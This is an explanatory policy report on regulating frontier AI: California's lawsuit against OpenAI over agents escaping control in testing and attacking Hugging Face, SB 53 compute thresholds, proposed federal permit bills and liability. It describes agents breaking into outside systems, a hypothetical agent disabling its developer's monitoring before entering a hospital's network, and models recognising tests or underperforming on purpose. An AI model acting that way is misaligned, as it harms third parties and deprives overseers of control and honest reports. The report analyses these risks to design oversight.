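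The state also says in its complaint that OpenAI admitted to the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The number is alarming, but how serious it is depends on whether OpenAI counted attacks on other companies or lesser incidents, such as an agent briefly reaching a forbidden website and doing nothing there. The state says it cannot tell how serious the incidents were because OpenAI refused to provide details of all of them. According to the complaint, the company answered subpoenas with some public information, its own blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders.

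OpenAI disputes this account. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the suit appeared to single out OpenAI over a problem that every major AI developer had identified. He said that since July the company had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying agents that depart from its instructions or goals (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Pusateri added that OpenAI had engaged constructively with the Attorney General and would continue to.

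The disclosures by Anthropic and Meta support OpenAI's point that the problem is common. They also make the attack look more foreseeable, if OpenAI's staff already knew that agents behaved this way. How common the problem is does not affect the claim about misleading statements, which depends on what OpenAI told the public and what its staff knew at the time. No court has yet tested these allegations.

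A win could give California more than SB 53 offers. The state wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from the allegedly risky conduct. The unfair-competition law caps civil penalties at $2,500 per violation, so the total depends on how the court counts violations. The maximum would be $200,000 if it counted 80 incidents, or $2.5 billion if it counted a million Californians who had received a misleading assurance.

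Lawsuits are slow. California's DMV took 22 days to suspend Cruise's permits, while the state took almost four months to sue OpenAI, and filing a suit does not stop any tests. The state must also prove its case without the records it says OpenAI is withholding, unless a court orders the company to produce them. If OpenAI had needed a permit for such tests, the state could have suspended the permit over an incomplete answer.

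### Powerful models below the compute threshold

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed on 4 December 2026 that most of the Claude models the company had released that year were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, the threshold in SB 53 (Kaplan 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). Some of these models had advanced the frontier, and Kaplan wrote that public estimates of their training compute had typically been too high.

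The models appear to fall below SB 53's threshold even when later training stages are counted. Developers first train a model on a huge body of text (pretraining), then improve it through further stages such as reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers. SB 53 counts the original training run together with later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes. Anthropic's figure also includes the later stages, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a forum post that cites a clarification by Anthropic's Sam McCandlish.

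Compute used to be a better guide to what a model could do. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* explains that when the EU drafted its AI Act, pretraining accounted for 90–99% of total compute, and more pretraining compute reliably produced a stronger model. Developers now also improve models a lot through reinforcement learning, training data written by other models, and distillation, in which a smaller model learns from the output of a larger one. Rules often don't count some of this work.

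Suppose a developer trains a large model with 3 × 10^26 operations and never releases it. It then trains a smaller model from scratch on the large model's answers, using 4 × 10^25 operations, and spends another 2 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning. The smaller model's total is 6 × 10^25, well below SB 53's threshold, although much of its ability comes from the larger model. The larger model's training would probably not count towards that total, because SB 53 counts later changes to an existing model and the smaller model is a new one.

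Better training methods have a similar effect. Vladimir Nesov guessed that methods introduced in 2026 made each operation about three times as productive. If so, a model that once took 3 × 10^26 operations to train would now take 10^26. A second improvement of the same size would reduce that to about 3.3 × 10^25, and a developer could release an equally capable model without the reports that SB 53 required for the first.

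The law does not cover Anthropic's models below the threshold, but there is no evidence that Anthropic designed them to avoid it. Using less compute saves money, and the company volunteered the information. Kaplan's statement covers most of Anthropic's 2026 models, but not all. Nesov guessed that the strongest ones exceeded 10^26, and a single such model would make Anthropic a frontier developer with duties under SB 53.

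Anthropic also appears to have gone beyond what the law requires. It published a framework for complying with SB 53 in December 2025, and in February 2026 it released a system card with Claude Opus 4.6. Nesov thinks that model was probably below the law's threshold, in which case the system card was voluntary. Anthropic could then stop publishing such reports for its smaller models without breaking SB 53, and a less careful developer might never publish them. The public would have to rely on a company's view of which models deserve a report, as it did with GPT-4.1.

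The EU's law is less exposed to this problem. Its threshold is ten times lower, so it probably covers many models that SB 53 misses. Unlike California, the European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, based on other evidence such as its abilities or number of users.

*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommends using compute only as a first filter. A model above the threshold would get regulators' attention and closer testing, which would help decide which safeguards it needs. Regulators would update the threshold over time and combine it with other measures. It is safer for the filter to catch too many models than to miss a dangerous one, because testing will clear the harmless models, while under SB 53 nobody has a duty to look again at a model the filter missed.

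Finding a better trigger than a count of operations is hard. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that developers agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. This would account for better pretraining methods, which a count of operations ignores. But pretraining loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, as Kaplan points out, so two models with the same loss could differ greatly in their ability to write code or attack a computer system.

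California will have to weigh such trade-offs when its technology department reviews SB 53's definitions each year. The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14* calls for definitions that are simple, that developers can apply before they start training, and that outsiders can verify. A count of operations is simple, and developers can apply it before training because they plan their computing budgets in advance. But it is hard for outsiders to verify, as the mistaken estimates of Claude's compute show. If the definition relied on tests of a model's abilities instead, an outsider with access could check whether the law applied, but the developer would not know until it had trained the model.

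An earlier version of SB 53 would have let the Attorney General change by regulation which developers the law covered. Legislators removed that power, according to the California Assembly, so a dangerous model below the threshold will stay outside the law until the legislature amends it.

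## What would make a permit for frontier AI models enforceable?

Three bills before Congress in December 2026 would let the federal government block a dangerous model, and one of them would require approval before release. A permit that applied only at release would not have covered the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI was still evaluating the agents involved.

### Approval on the model of drugs and aircraft

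Proposals for AI permits often borrow from drug and aircraft regulation. An American drug company must send the FDA its plans before it tests a new drug on people, and may begin after 30 days if the FDA has not objected. It then runs larger trials, and can sell the drug only if the FDA concludes from the results that the drug is safe and works. An aircraft maker needs the FAA's approval for a design and for any major change to it.

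Daniel Carpenter and Carson Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, call this approval regulation and doubt that simply copying it would suit AI. It is hard to define exactly what product the regulator has approved, because the developer, its business customers and the makers of add-on tools can all change what a model does. The possible harms are also less well understood than a drug's side effects, so it is harder to design a trial that would reveal them.

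OpenAI called for licences for powerful models in 2023, but policy has since moved towards published safety frameworks, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal revived the idea of licensing in September 2025. Their bill would bar developers from deploying an advanced system until it met safety criteria in a Department of Energy testing programme, according to Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025). The programme was also meant to give Congress evidence for later rules (U.S. Congress, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, 2025).

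### The bills before Congress

The three bills of late 2026 would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). A draft that Anthropic circulated in October is narrower.

| Proposal | Who tests | When the government can stop a model | State laws |
|---|---|---|---|
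| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Before any release, by withholding approval | Stronger ones survive |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Independent verification organisations | When the model is dangerous, though there are no binding federal safety standards | Stronger ones survive |
| SAFE AI Act, discussion draft | Government evaluators inside the company | When the risk of release seems unacceptable, or in an emergency | Stronger ones survive |
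| Anthropic's draft | Registered private evaluators, whom the developer may pay | When it can show a court an imminent catastrophic risk | Overrides some |

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, introduced on 3 December according to the Targeted News Service, comes closest to a full permit regime. Hashim and colleagues write that it would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach. In June President Trump had signed an order asking developers to submit frontier models voluntarily for a 30-day review, according to Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026). But under MONITOR, a developer could not release a model without approval.

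Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act relies more on stopping a model in an emergency. According to the Office of Congresswoman Trahan's *FRONTIER Act section by section* (2026), which describes the July version, a developer that received an emergency order could ask for a quick hearing, at which the Secretary of Commerce would have to justify the order. The developer could then go to a federal court in Washington. Each violation could bring a penalty of up to $10 million per day, so a developer that ignored an order for 90 days could owe $900 million. SB 53's maximum is $1 million per violation.

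The SAFE AI Act would do the most to cover risks that arise before release. Its evaluators would test models before both internal and external deployment, and models would have to meet government standards. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, could also make companies "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities". The Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) adds that violations would carry civil penalties. But apart from the emergency powers, most of the bill would not take effect for 18 months, so if Congress passed it in March 2027, most duties would begin in September 2028.

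Anthropic's draft bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) explains that the risk must come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Evaluators would have to report such a risk within 72 hours of finishing their assessment. If they found it in the first week of a six-week assessment, they could apparently wait until after the sixth week to report it. Imminence would also be hard to show for a model that might help someone build a weapon over a year.

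Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, writes that Anthropic's draft bill would arguably make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is now. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that Anthropic called the part on state laws "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite it.

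### Should federal law override state law?

Earlier federal drafts would have blocked many state AI laws. FRONTIER's July version, which grew out of a June discussion draft called the Great American AI Act, barred states from placing new substantive obligations on developers over catastrophic risk. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the June draft the best federal framework yet proposed, but thought its sweeping override of state laws made it worse than nothing as written. A September Senate draft paired a power to block unsafe models with an override of state laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

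Developers have a fair argument for a single national permit. A model is the same product in every state, and fifty approval tests would multiply the cost and delay without a proportional gain in safety. But a federal override of state laws could remove California's reporting duties and Illinois's audits before anything replaced them. With a delay like the SAFE AI Act's, that gap could last 18 months. If Congress wants one set of rules, it could delay the override until the federal duties take effect.

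### Amodei's plan to slow development

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further than the company's draft. He called for compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies and a government power to block risky training. He also proposed that developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause.

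The wait would cover internal use, which a release permit does not. It would give evaluators time to check whether a model sabotages work or hides its abilities before it can influence its successor. *How to pace the US frontier*, by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, suggests a longer wait, under which companies could use a model for AI research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier. The public would then probably get new models before the developer's own researchers could use them, which would give outsiders time to find problems.

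### One model from training to an incident

Suppose Congress combined the stricter parts of these proposals into one permit. An imaginary developer, Larch, wants to train and sell a model called Larch 4.

| Step | Trigger | Evidence due | Independent check | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | A company above a set level of research spending begins a large training run | Planned computation and safety plan | Records from cloud and data-centre companies | Order to pause training |
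| Internal use | Staff or agents first use the model for real work | Monitoring plan and tests for sabotage | Evaluators inside the company read the logs | Limits on the model's tasks, including building its successor |
| Testing | Larch applies to release the model | All results, including failed tests | Evaluators repeat a random sample | Refusal |
| Limited release | The first outside user, in any country | Monthly use and incidents | Reports from customers | Cap on users, or withdrawal |
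| Major update | New weights, tools or permissions, or weaker safeguards | Comparison with the approved version | Unannounced tests of the public service | Return to the approved version |
| Incident | An agent enters someone else's system without permission | Notice within 72 hours, then full logs | The victim's own report | Restriction, then suspension |

If the permit depended on the computation used to train each model, Larch could train a huge model, keep it private and sell a smaller one that had learned from it. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes a trigger based on the company instead, such as its total spending on AI research. That would cover both models. Larch might then move the work to a subsidiary, so the rule would have to count affiliates' spending too.

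Larch's engineers then start using Larch 4 to write code for Larch 5. The company might say this is only a test, or that an engineer supervises the work, much as Uber and Tesla pointed to the person behind the wheel. The permit should therefore apply whether or not anyone supervises, as California's 2026 definition does for cars.

Developers could evade Amodei's waiting period differently, by splitting a large improvement into smaller ones. Suppose the wait applies to any model that scores at least 20% higher than the one before. If Larch trains four versions, each scoring 10% higher than the last, none has to wait, although the fourth scores 46% higher than the model Larch began with. If the rule instead compared each version with the last one that had completed a full wait, the second version would trigger it, because it scores 21% higher than the starting model.

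When Larch applies to release the model, its test results look reassuring, but the model might have recognised the tests, as Volkswagen's cars did, or Larch might have trained it to do badly on tests of dangerous abilities. AI Futures Project thinks evaluators could probably detect deliberate underperformance by training the model further on the tasks it fails and by reviewing how it was trained. Both methods require access that developers can currently refuse. Given the results in Gujarat, Larch also should not choose or pay its evaluators.

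Larch now offers the model to a few thousand customers, who give it 100,000 tasks. If a dangerous failure happens once in a million tasks, there is about a 90% chance that none will occur in this trial. A clean record would therefore be weak evidence that rare disasters won't happen. The trial is still useful for discovering how people misuse the model, and it limits the harm if they do. Larch might try to avoid this step by launching abroad first or calling the launch an experiment, so the requirement applies from the first outside user in any country.

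Six months later, Larch lets the model spend customers' money and run programs on their computers. The model's weights haven't changed, so Larch says it is still the model the regulator approved. Boeing's extension of MCAS to low speeds shows the danger of that argument. A regulator can discover new features of a public service by using it, but needs someone inside the company to notice changes to a model that only staff can use.

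Finally, one of Larch's agents breaks into a hospital's computers. Larch reports the break-in on time but leaves out that the agent had first switched off the company's monitoring. The DMV could suspend Cruise over its omission without proving intent, and an AI regulator would need the same power. The hospital can describe the break-in, but it knows nothing about Larch's monitoring, so a regulator would learn of the omission only from the logs or an employee. The permit should therefore require Larch to keep its logs where an agent cannot alter them.

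### Where the comparison with cars fails

Once a developer has published its model's weights, it cannot recall the copies that others have downloaded. Suspending its permit would stop further releases by that company but would not affect those copies. The regulator therefore has to decide whether to allow publication before it happens, and could first require a period of hosted use, when the developer can still switch the model off. Stolen weights cannot be recalled either, so a permit to train would also need to cover security, even for a model that its developer never meant to publish.

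AI developers also update their products much more often than aircraft makers do, and this determines how many evaluators a regulator needs. METR's November report on Anthropic took about 27.5 person-weeks. If five developers each needed four reviews of that size a year, the regulator would need about 12 evaluators, each working 46 weeks a year. If each developer instead issued an update every two weeks and every update needed a full review, the regulator would need about 78. Most updates should therefore get a quick comparison with the approved version, and only those that add dangerous abilities or remove safeguards should get a full review.

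A widely used model is also harder to withdraw than a robotaxi service like Cruise, whose passengers could take another taxi. Shutting down a model that hospitals and businesses rely on would harm people who had done nothing wrong, and the developer would know that the government was reluctant to do that. A permit could reduce the harm by requiring the developer to keep the last approved version ready to replace the new one. Customers would temporarily lose some performance but could keep working.

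An enforceable permit requires the technical ability to turn a model off. The AI Kill Switch Act would make developers of the most powerful systems maintain the ability to slow, suspend or shut them down, according to *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, 2026). The bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown in certain emergencies, according to *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (Roll Call, 2026). The switch would work on models that developers host, but not on copies that other people control.

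Some sanctions hurt the developer far more than its customers. The regulator could stop the company from signing up new users, giving its agents internet access, or using the model in its own research, and could also limit further training. AI Futures Project proposes making every developer use at least 70% of its computing power to serve outside customers and 25% for safety research that it publishes, which would leave 5% for making models more capable. The group intends this to slow the whole industry, but a regulator could impose something similar on one company that had broken its permit. Customers would keep their existing service while the company fell behind its rivals, so developers would find the threat more credible than a shutdown.

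### Objections to licensing AI

A permit requirement can't work well without capable people to review the applications. A release requirement would bind developers "in proportion to CAISI's capacity", according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). The Washington Examiner opinion article *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* argues for licensing private verifiers because nobody yet knows how much testing is enough to call a model safe, and a market for testing would attract money and talent. That uncertainty is a good reason to fund more research on testing, but a weaker reason to keep the government from running the tests, since private verifiers wouldn't know how much is enough either. The Institute points out that with only about five frontier developers, government assessments might be faster and more independent.

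Delay also does harm when researchers and patients have to wait for a model that may help them. The economist Sam Peltzman estimated in 1973 that the number of new drugs fell by more than half after Congress tightened approval in 1962, although other causes may explain part of the fall. Letting developers go ahead if the regulator misses a deadline would prevent endless waiting, as the FDA's 30-day rule does for clinical trials. But an understaffed regulator would then let models through unexamined. A safer rule would allow the regulator one extension and require it to give its reasons publicly.

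David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The worry is reasonable because established companies can afford lawyers and evaluators more easily than start-ups can, and a common waiting period could preserve the leaders' advantage. A spending threshold would exempt nearly all start-ups but would still burden a well-funded newcomer. Companies can also capture a law by weakening it. Anthropic's draft would let developers pay their evaluators and would require the government to go to court to block a model, so a lenient permit may deserve more suspicion than a strict one.

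Foreign competitors might catch up while American companies wait for approval. If a rival is six months behind, one 90-day wait uses up about half the lead. AI Futures Project argues that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, which would have less capable models to learn from or steal. That should offset some of the loss, but it would not stop a rival that makes its own discoveries. An American permit also cannot keep people from downloading a foreign model whose weights are public. A permit makes the most sense for risks that developers create themselves, such as agents escaping during tests, because it reduces those risks whatever foreign companies do.

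A government could also abuse its discretion. AI Futures Project warns that officials could more easily target a company they dislike through judgements about how risky it is than through a limit on computing power that applies equally to everyone. Published reasons and quick appeals would reduce this danger but not remove it.

### Limits in the American constitution

If Congress required approval for AI models as it does for drugs, the law could violate the First Amendment's protection of free speech. A federal appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the amendment covers computer source code, and courts are especially suspicious of rules that require official permission to publish. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a film-licensing system and held that such systems need quick decisions, prompt court review and a censor who must prove that a film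 is unprotected.

This conflicts with a main strength of permit regimes, that the applicant has to show its product is safe. FRONTIER's July procedure fits the *Freedman* rules fairly well, because the Secretary would have to justify an emergency order. MONITOR's approval requirement is more open to challenge, at least from a developer that wants to publish its weights. A rule about what agents may do on a company's own servers looks more like ordinary regulation of conduct. The law on AI is unsettled. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, in a case about a teenager's death, declined to hold at that stage that a chatbot's output was protected speech.

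Vague triggers are also risky in court. After *Loper Bright* (2024), federal judges no longer defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute. A developer that argued its model fell outside the law, as Uber argued about its cars, could win even if the regulator's interpretation was reasonable. Congress would do better to define "internal use" and "major update" itself than to leave the definitions to the regulator.

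### Liability and disclosure as alternatives

Instead of requiring permission, the government could make developers pay for the harm they cause. Nobody would have to predict every danger, and a company that knew its model was risky would have a reason to take precautions that no regulator had thought of. The SAFE AI Act would do some of this by holding developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties.

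The law professor Steven Shavell compared the two approaches in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984). Liability works well when companies understand the risks better than regulators do, but badly when the harm could exceed what a company can pay or when victims are unlikely to sue. If a model has a 1% chance of causing $500 billion of damage and its developer could pay at most $100 billion, the expected harm is $5 billion, but the developer expects to pay only $1 billion. It would therefore refuse to spend $2 billion on a precaution that removed the risk, although society would gain from it. Compulsory insurance could narrow the gap, if any insurer would sell that much coverage.

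Disclosure is cheaper and easier to introduce than a permit. After Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, state legislators turned from liability towards transparency (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Disclosure rules give officials time to learn, and a mistaken one does less harm because a bad reporting form does not keep a useful model off the market. In September 2026, a coalition including Consumer Reports and Common Sense Media told the Senate that transparency would fall short without binding federal standards, in a letter published by the advocacy group ARI (2026). The attack on Hugging Face supports the coalition's position, because Hugging Face could not have protected itself by reading OpenAI's safety reports.

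Congress could combine all three by requiring developers to get permission for the most dangerous steps, publish the results, and pay for any harm that still occurs. A developer might then argue in court that its permit proved it had been careful. The Institute for Security and Technology recommends against giving developers a blanket exemption from liability for severe harms, though it notes that someone still has to turn this principle into a workable standard. Similarly, under federal law, a car manufacturer that meets the safety standards can still be liable for a defect.
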